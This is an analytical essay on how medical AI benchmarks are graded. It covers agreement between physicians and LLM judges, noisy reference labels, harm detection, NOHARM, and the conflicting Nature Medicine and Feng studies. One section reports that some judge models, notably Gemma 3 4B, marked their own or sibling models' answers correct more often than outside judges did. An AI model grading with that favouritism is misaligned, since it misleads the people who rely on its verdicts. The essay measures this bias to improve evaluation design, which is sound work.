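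Nine language models graded the same answers with nearly the same instructions. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, close to the 0.709 for a physician. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616, and the small model Gemma 3 4B reached only 0.327. The interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so it may be somewhat better or clearly worse than a typical physician. All nine models were small or inexpensive and used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

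How well the physicians agreed also depended on which model had written the answers.

| Model that wrote the answers | Average kappa between physicians |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano wrote the best answers and were the only models with at least 60% correct, but their kappas were the lowest. The prevalence effect can't explain this, because it should have lowered kappa more for the weak models, most of whose answers were wrong. Raw agreement was 88% to 89% for the two smallest models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa of 0.56 implies only about 80%, assuming that 60% to 75% of its answers were correct. The physicians apparently found the better models' answers harder to judge, perhaps because more of them were nearly right. An LLM judge validated mainly on weak models'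 answers may therefore do worse on strong models' answers.

#### Who declines to judge

The models could abstain, just as the physicians could. The physicians abstained more often on questions they considered difficult, but most models did not.

| Grader | Easiest questions | Second group | Third group | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 13.7% |
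| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

The two models that agreed best with the physicians never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each. In the earlier version of their paper, Philipp and colleagues interpret this as a near-absence of clinical caution. They are more careful in the later version, where they point out that a model's use of a label doesn't show whether it was uncertain.

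The later reading is easier to defend. The instructions told graders to abstain when they lacked expertise, and a neurologist may have good reason to skip a question about paediatrics that a language model can answer. Abstaining more often also wouldn't help by itself. Gemma 3 4B abstained in 6.4% of its verdicts and was still the least accurate judge. Abstaining helps when a judge skips the verdicts it would have got wrong, and Philipp and colleagues recommend testing directly whether judges do this.

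When a physician abstains, somebody knows to ask another. But a wrong verdict from Gemini 3 Flash looks the same as a right one, so a benchmark that relies on it needs some other way to choose answers for human review.

#### Judges that favour their relatives

Philipp and colleagues also checked whether the models favoured their own answers. They compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of models from other families on the same answers, so that they wouldn't mistake good answers for favouritism. Gemma 3 4B marked its own answers correct 16.3 percentage points more often than the outside models did, and it marked answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B correct 11.5 points more often. GPT-5.4 Mini marked GPT-5 Nano's answers correct 6.6 points more often than the outside models did. Qwen3-4B marked its own answers correct 4.4 points less often.

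Biases of this size can reverse a close ranking, and adding more questions won't remove them. They aren't inevitable, though. In the hospital study, jurors scored diagnoses from their own company's models an average of at most 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. These jurors were larger models and had a detailed answer key, either of which may have reduced the bias. Philipp and colleagues recommend using judges from a different model family than the models they grade where possible, and checking the judges regularly against physicians' labels.

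### When the reference labels are wrong

Noise in experts' verdicts affects the measured accuracy of any medical AI system, including one that makes diagnoses. Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) discuss the problem in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*. A simple case shows how it arises. Suppose that a system gives the right yes-or-no verdict with probability a, that the reference label is right with probability b, and that their errors are independent. They match when both are right or both are wrong, so

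measured accuracy = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the labels are 90% accurate, a perfect system scores 90%, a system that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The true five-point gap between the last two systems shrinks to four points, and detecting it takes about one and a half times as many questions. Taking the majority of three independent labels raises both the accuracy of the reference and the perfect system's score to 97%.

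Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the labels are still 90% accurate and a system is wrong on 5% of cases, all of which are also mislabeled. The system matches the label on the 90% of cases where both are right and the 5% where both are wrong, so it scores 95%. A perfect system would score only 90%. The benchmark would therefore rank the worse system first, and adding cases would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. An LLM judge is at risk of this if its training data or answer key contains the same misconceptions held by the experts who check the judge.

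### Scoring against the whole range of opinion

A majority label treats a 6-to-4 vote in the same way as a unanimous one. An alternative is to keep all the experts' verdicts and ask the judge for a probability that an expert would accept the answer. If the judge gives a probability p and a share s of the experts accept the answer, the average squared difference between p and the experts' individual verdicts (1 for accept, 0 for reject) is

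(p − s)² + s(1 − s)

The judge can reduce (p − s)² to zero by predicting the split correctly. The remainder, s(1 − s), comes from the experts' disagreement, and no judge can reduce it.

Suppose that seven of ten physicians accept an answer. A judge that gives the answer a 0.7 probability of being correct has a mean squared error of 0.21, all of it from the physicians' disagreement. A judge that gives a probability of 1 has an error of 0.30, because its distance from the physicians' acceptance rate adds 0.09. Majority scoring would count both judges as right. Scoring by squared error rewards a judge for recognising which answers divide physicians. A probability near one half could also mark an answer for human review, which the German study's abstain option failed to do for the best judges.

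Two judges can be compared in this way even if each answer has only a few expert verdicts, because s(1 − s) is the same for both. Finding out whether a particular answer divides physicians requires more verdicts. A share of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with ten verdicts and 32 with two. The 200 German questions that every physician graded would suit this analysis, but most HealthBench cases have only two verdicts.

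But an automated judge shouldn't necessarily reproduce every expert verdict. The panel that gave a low score because it overlooked the tuberculosis diagnosis was wrong, and a judge that predicted that score would be rewarded for matching a lapse. Having the same physicians grade some answers twice would show how much of the spread in scores comes from such lapses.

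## What agreement can and cannot show about a medical benchmark's validity

Researchers check automated graders against experts' scores, so a benchmark's conclusions can be no better than what those scores measure. A benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support, and agreement among the experts is only part of the evidence that claim needs. A benchmark is therefore not necessarily valid because the experts agreed closely, or invalid because they agreed only moderately.

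### From moderate agreement to an invalid benchmark

Moderate agreement among experts grading the same answers does not show that their scores are mostly error, as the argument against a benchmark assumes. Error makes up 80% of the variance in scores when the single-rater ICC is 0.20, but only 36% when it is 0.64. Even when the ICC is low, the errors may be small if the answers were all about equally good.

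Even if single scores are mostly error, a benchmark's results usually are not, because they are averages of many scores. In the *Nature Medicine* study by Vishwanath and colleagues, reliability was about 0.15 for single answers but about 0.93 for whole systems. The results can still be mostly error if there are very few questions or if each model had its own small panel of graders.

The last premise, that unreliable results can't support a conclusion, is correct, but it applies to the result someone wants to use, not to each score used to calculate it.

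The argument is strongest when raters disagree because they want different things. Suppose half of all physicians prefer short answers, half prefer thorough ones, and each gives a 4 to the model with the style they prefer and a 2 to the other. With enough raters, both models average 3 with a tiny standard error, even though no physician thinks the models are equal. If 60% of one hospital's panel prefers short answers, the concise model wins there by 3.2 to 2.8. At a hospital with the opposite mix, it loses by the same margin. Adding physicians at either hospital makes its result more precise but doesn't bring the two results closer together.

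### High agreement and shared bias

The opposite mistake is to treat high agreement as proof of validity. An ICC counts everything that raters agree about as signal, whether or not it matters to patients. To see the effect, split an answer's "true quality" into two parts:

qᵢ = vᵢ + sᵢ

Here vᵢ is the answer's value to the patient and sᵢ is anything else that all the raters reward, such as fluent writing. Suppose that the two parts are unrelated, with variances of 0.10 and 0.15, and that each rater's error has a variance of 0.25. The single-rater ICC is 0.25/0.50, or 0.50. The correlation between the mean of k raters' scores and the value to the patient is

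√[0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25/k)]

With one rater, the correlation is 0.45. With twenty, the reliability of the mean rises to 0.95, but the correlation rises only to 0.62. No number of raters can raise it above 0.63, because the panel is measuring a mixture of value and style.

Physicians' preferences vary with answer length. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers from four AI systems and judge, among other things, which was more factually accurate. On that question, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 6 percentage points more often than it lost when its answer was longer, but lost 26 points more often than it won when its answer was shorter. The other three systems also did better when their answers were longer. A shared preference for length would produce this pattern, but the pattern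 doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may contain more correct facts.

The physicians also judged which answer had more authoritative sources. Two-thirds of them saw no citations and had to judge from the text, which sometimes named a guideline. The specialised tool OpenEvidence still had its largest lead on this question, at 39 points. Averaging made the lead statistically clear, but the physicians who saw no citations may have been rating how authoritative the answers sounded.

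Format may also have affected the *Nature Medicine* scores. OpenEvidence averaged 2.84 out of 4 for clarity, its lowest mark. If its overall mean of 3.24 weights the four criteria equally, it averaged about 3.37 on correctness, completeness and safety. A reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers across systems. According to the *Peer Review File*, Vishwanath and colleagues declined because verbosity and layout affect a tool's usability in practice. That is a good reason not to match the answers when comparing which product clinicians would rather read, but not when comparing medical knowledge.

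Raters can also share a mistake, like the specialists who marked a diagnosis down because they all missed its mention of tuberculosis. Or they can agree about something unimportant. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested three models on five clinical scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. Automated graders matched the experts' verdicts on 93% to 95% of 552 judgments. The models met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. These percentages are rough because there were only five scenarios. Still, graders could have agreed just as well on a test with only minor criteria, and the models would have scored much higher.

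### Four uses of expert scores

*Ranking models* requires the least agreement on individual answers. The evidence for a ranking should include the standard error of the difference between two models' scores and show that the same raters, or randomly assigned ones, graded both models. The questions and raters must also resemble those the ranking is meant to apply to.

*Claiming that a model meets a fixed standard*, such as an average of 3.5 out of 4, is harder because raters' leniency no longer cancels out. In the earlier example with three raters and 100 questions, the standard error of one model's mean was 0.14 points once leniency counted. A model would therefore need to average nearly 3.8 for researchers to be confident that it would meet the standard with other raters. More questions would barely help, so supporting such a claim requires many raters and a measure of absolute agreement.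 It also requires evidence that the standard is meaningful. Researchers could gather this evidence by mixing in answers from practising doctors and answers with known errors.

*Judging one answer for one patient* depends on the single-rater reliability and the standard error of measurement. For scores like those in the *Nature Medicine* study, where the error variance was about 0.46, one clinician's score is uncertain by about 1.3 points either way on a four-point scale. Adding more questions to the benchmark wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. Several clinicians would have to grade that answer independently, with the patient's details in front of them.

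Judging how well raters detect rare harm requires knowing how many harmful answers they catch and how many harmless ones they flag, which a coefficient of agreement doesn't show. It also requires far more answers than most studies collect.

### When one answer in a hundred is harmful

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmful. Each physician catches 70% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others, and their mistakes are independent. Among 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful. One physician flags 70 of these and 198 harmless ones, so only 26% of the flagged answers are harmful.

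Two physicians agree on 95.7% of the answers, mostly because neither flags them. PABAK is 2 × 0.957 − 1, or 0.91. Each physician flags 2.68% of answers, so chance agreement is 0.0268² + 0.9732², or 94.8%, and

κ = (0.957 − 0.948) / (1 − 0.948) = 0.18

This is the prevalence effect again, in its most extreme form. The PABAK of 0.91 does not reveal that three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

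Combining three physicians helps a great deal, but the rule for combining them matters.

| Rule for calling an answer harmful | Harmful answers caught, of 100 | Harmless answers flagged, of 9,900 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician flags it | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| At least two of three flag it | 78 | 12 | 87% |
| All three flag it | 34 | fewer than 1 | over 99% |
| At least one of three flags it | 97 | 582 | 14% |

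A majority vote of three physicians catches more of the harmful answers than one physician does and raises far fewer false alarms. This depends on the physicians making independent mistakes. If all three miss the same subtle harms and believe the same medical myths, they flag the same 268 answers. Their raw agreement is then 100% and their kappa is 1, but only 26% of the answers they flag are harmful.

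False alarms also make it harder to compare models. If one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another 2%, the share of answers that one physician flags rises only from 2.7% to 3.4%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 13,300 answers per model with one physician grading each answer, 4,400 with a majority vote of three physicians, and 3,100 even with perfect graders.

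These figures depend on how common harm is. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbots' responses to real patients' questions unsafe. At those rates, between 65% and 84% of the same physician's flags would be right. Harm is hard to measure this way only when it is rare, but it should be rare in any model that people want to call safe.

### The harm flags in the *Nature Medicine* study

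The *Peer Review File* for the *Nature Medicine* study reports a PABAK of 0.86 for clinicians' harm flags and 0.95 for their invented-content flags, and describes this agreement as high. These values correspond to raw agreement of 93% and 97.5%. Clinicians would have agreed equally often if they had flagged answers at random, at rates of 3.6% for harm and 1.3% for invented content.

Three clinicians judged each answer for harm, and pairs of them disagreed 7% of the time, so the three split on about 63 of the 600 answers. On the rest, either all three flagged harm or none did. Readers would need to know how many answers got two or three flags to tell whether the clinicians recognised the same harmful answers.

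Vishwanath and colleagues' significance tests gave whole-number statistics, which suggests that very few answers were flagged as harmful or as containing invented content. They used Cochran's Q, which tests whether several systems answering the same questions have the same share of flagged answers, and report Q = 4.00 (P = 0.55) for harm and Q = 5.00 (P = 0.42) for invented content. If the tests used majority verdicts, two harmful answers, by different systems to different questions, would give exactly 4.00, and a single answer with invented content would give exactly 5.00. Other counts can produce the same values, such as six harmful answers and four with invented content.

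If there were two harmful answers, the test couldn't have found a difference, because P would have been 0.08 even if one system had written both. With a single flagged answer, P is 0.42 whichever system wrote it. On this reading, nearly all the split verdicts came from one clinician flagging an answer that two colleagues accepted, and kappa for harm was close to zero.

Vishwanath and colleagues write that safety outcomes "did not differ across models", but their results show only that the study found no evidence of a difference. They also write that clinical tools are "likely safe for routine use", according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Testing 100 questions can't establish that the tools meet a fixed standard of safety, because a system that gave no harmful answers to those questions could still give them up to 3% of the time.

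After a reviewer asked for an analysis of errors, Vishwanath and colleagues sorted 101 optional notes that the same clinicians had written about low-scoring answers. Thirty-three described omissions of safety-critical information. Twelve of these concerned OpenEvidence, eight Google's AI Overview, four each GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, three UpToDate and two Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers caution that they devised the categories afterwards and that several notes may describe the same answer. But the tally suggests that a flag for harmful content misses harm caused by omissions.

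### How NOHARM defines and measures harm

The safety benchmark NOHARM counts both kinds of harm. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built it from 100 requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9.

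| Rating | Meaning | When it counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | Appropriate; leaving it out risks mild, moderate or severe harm | The model omits it |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Never counted as harm |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Inappropriate; doing it risks mild, moderate or severe harm | The model recommends it |

Because the experts rate actions instead of answers, researchers can reuse the ratings for every new model. An automated grader only has to identify which actions an answer recommends. Wu and colleagues found that following a system's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing would have risked it in 37%. Omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors.

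The benchmark has two measures of agreement, and neither shows how well physicians agree that an answer is severely harmful. Under the first, experts are "concordant" when their three ratings span no more than two points, as they did for 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 meet this definition even though one expert expects mild harm if the action is omitted and another expects severe harm. Physicians who agreed that an action was appropriate and then chose among 7, 8 and 9 at random would be concordant every time. The experts' ratings spanned at most one point for 84% of actions, compared with 56% for such random choices. This suggests some agreement about severity too, unless the experts favoured one of the ratings.

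The second measure is a weighted kappa of 0.80 between the automated grader and three physicians, compared with 0.78 among the physicians. These figures describe agreement about whether an answer includes an action, but they don't measure how dangerous it would be to leave that action out.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that severity ratings are noisy, and count an action as severe only if all three experts do. If each expert independently recognised 70% of the truly severe actions, the rule would count only 34% of them as severe. The benchmark may therefore understate severe harm. It may also overstate it, because the grader often counts an action as omitted if an answer only implies it. High agreement also can't show whether the list of actions is complete. Eight language models proposed the actions, so the list may lack actions that none of them proposed.

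NOHARM also includes ten variations of every case, for a total of 1,100 cases. Results for versions of the same case are strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85), so the full set contains about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. The benchmark is better suited to finding which systems make severe errors on difficult cases, and what kinds of errors those are, than to estimating how often patients would be harmed in practice. Wu and colleagues don't treat the error rates as estimates of that harm.

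### The dispute over the *Nature Medicine* study

In NOHARM, clinical tools that search medical sources did better than general-purpose models, the reverse of the *Nature Medicine* result. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that OpenEvidence had accused the *Nature Medicine* researchers of bias and "irredeemable" failings before this version of NOHARM appeared. According to Spichak, the company sent the journal a letter asking for a retraction and a public apology.

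In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes the company's first objection, contamination, meaning that models may have seen the test questions during training. This is a serious objection to the study's two public tests, MedQA and HealthBench, and the journal's reviewers had raised it too. It doesn't apply to the 100 queries from NYU Langone that the clinicians graded, because the hospital had never published them. OpenEvidence itself later used public tests to promote a new model, which answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, according to TechTarget.

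OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests in line with the institution's and journal's policies. Blinding the clinicians protects their scores from this kind of conflict, but the conflict could still affect which questions are asked and how each system is queried.

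UpToDate's objections bear more directly on the clinicians' scores. It criticised the "limited, non-reproducible sample" and the absence of a rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set, so nobody else can have the same answers regraded. Without a reference standard, the study shows only which answers the clinicians preferred, and that would be true even if they had agreed closely.

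Independent experts were divided about how much the study matters. Adam Rodman, a physician and a senior author of NOHARM, told Spichak that the study was in line with much of the evaluation literature. Both Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi found the clinicians' grading the most compelling part of the study. But Ghassemi also thought holistic grading would favour the general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational. The patient advocate Gilles Frydman dismissed the study as unrelated to real care. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, said OpenEvidence gave better answers than the frontier models, partly because of its layout and references, but that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "crazy".

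### A second study with the opposite order

Later in June 2026, Feng and colleagues collected the data for the four-system comparison mentioned above. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, lightly reworded them, and put them to OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each of 1,156 comparisons, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers side by side and chose which was better, and by how much, on five criteria.

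On accuracy, OpenEvidence won 25 percentage points more often than it lost (95% interval 18 to 31). Claude and Gemini were close to even, and GPT-5.5 lost 21 points more often than it won. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. The authors wrote the analysis plan in advance, analysed the data without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) gives a reason to keep OpenEvidence's role in mind. In Doximity's own comparison, based on 1,315 evaluations, physicians who expressed a preference favoured Doximity's product, DoxGPT.

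Physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues agreed about as weakly as those in the *Nature Medicine* study. Two physicians who compared the same answers gave ratings within one point of each other 74% to 77% of the time, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 for four criteria and 0.09 for ease of checking. Feng and colleagues call the higher values "moderate to high", but they are only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

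Agreement within one point is again a lenient measure. Physicians rated Gemini and Claude equally accurate about 45% of the time. Because ratings were so concentrated in the middle of the scale, two physicians choosing ratings at random in the same proportions would have been within one point of each other roughly 70% of the time.

### What agreement within a study cannot settle

The two studies reached opposite conclusions with similar levels of agreement.

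| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 from a hospital's own GPT system | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 clinicians | 149 physicians, from 12,000 invited |
| Task | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose the better of two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Through a browser | Through its programming interface |
| Agreement on single items | Alpha 0.10 to 0.20 | Weighted kappa 0.09 to 0.38 |
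| Highest-rated system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

The coefficients can't show which study is right. A gap between two systems in a study is the sum of three parts:

observed gap = general gap + effect of the study's design + sampling error

Agreement among raters helps to estimate the sampling error. But all the raters in a study grade answers to the same questions, obtained in the same way and presented in the same format. If one of these choices favours one system, it affects all the raters' scores alike and causes no disagreement. The two studies would still contradict each other if both had reported an ICC of 0.95.

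The source of the questions probably explains only part of the reversal, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the *Nature Medicine* study, a jury of three language models gave the general-purpose models 77 to 88 points out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6. When Feng and colleagues showed physicians answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by 14 points instead of 25. The smaller lead suggests that the questions matter, but the reversal must also come from something else, such as the grading method or the newer versions of the systems.

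How the researchers obtained the answers may also have affected the scores. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both by hand and through a programming interface, and the manual results were worse in every case. They ran the two sets of tests in different months, so updates to the products could explain the difference. But if copying answers from a browser lowers a tool's scores, OpenEvidence would have been at a disadvantage in the *Nature Medicine* study.

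The physicians' familiarity with OpenEvidence explains only part of its lead. It won on accuracy by 34 points among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and by 23 points among the others. A bigger concern is that the company itself sent the survey invitations, and only 1.2% of the invited physicians completed the survey. When Feng and colleagues resampled the physicians instead of the questions, the result hardly changed, so it doesn't depend on a few of the 149 who responded. But resampling those physicians can't show what the other 11,851 would have preferred.

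In a direct test, both panels would grade both sets of answers. If the order depended on which answers were graded, the cause would be the questions or how the researchers obtained the answers. If it depended on which panel did the grading, the cause would be the physicians or their grading instructions. Feng and colleagues have published their share of the material this test would need, but the hospital's queries remain private.

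Even that test would only show which answers physicians prefer. Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. OpenEvidence wrote of its own benchmark results that an answer is good if it helps a physician make a better decision. Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring whether AI helps physicians make better decisions when they had 101 physicians write plans for NOHARM cases, with and without AI. The physicians wrote better plans with AI, but they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. The cases were reconstructed, so there were no patient outcomes to compare.
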